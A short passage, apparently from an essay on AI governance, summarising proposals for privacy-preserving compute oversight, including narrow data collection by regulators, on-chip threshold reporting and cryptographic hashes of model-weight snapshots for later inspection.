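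Lu's narrower design would limit the companies covered and the information collected, using objective measurements and transaction records that providers already have. It would add technology that lets a regulator check whether a customer complied without seeing the underlying data. She accepts that a regulator who receives less information will learn less about the risk. The loss is small for a rule based on total compute, but a rule based on dangerous capabilities would still need tests of the model itself.

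Bernabei and colleagues similarly want software on chips to collect only limited information, such as whether a run has passed a threshold or snapshots of the model's weights. The threshold reading fits that aim well, but anyone who obtained a complete snapshot would have a copy of the model. The chip could instead send the regulator a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the snapshot, while the developer kept the snapshot. An inspector could later use the hash to check that the developer hadn't altered the snapshot.
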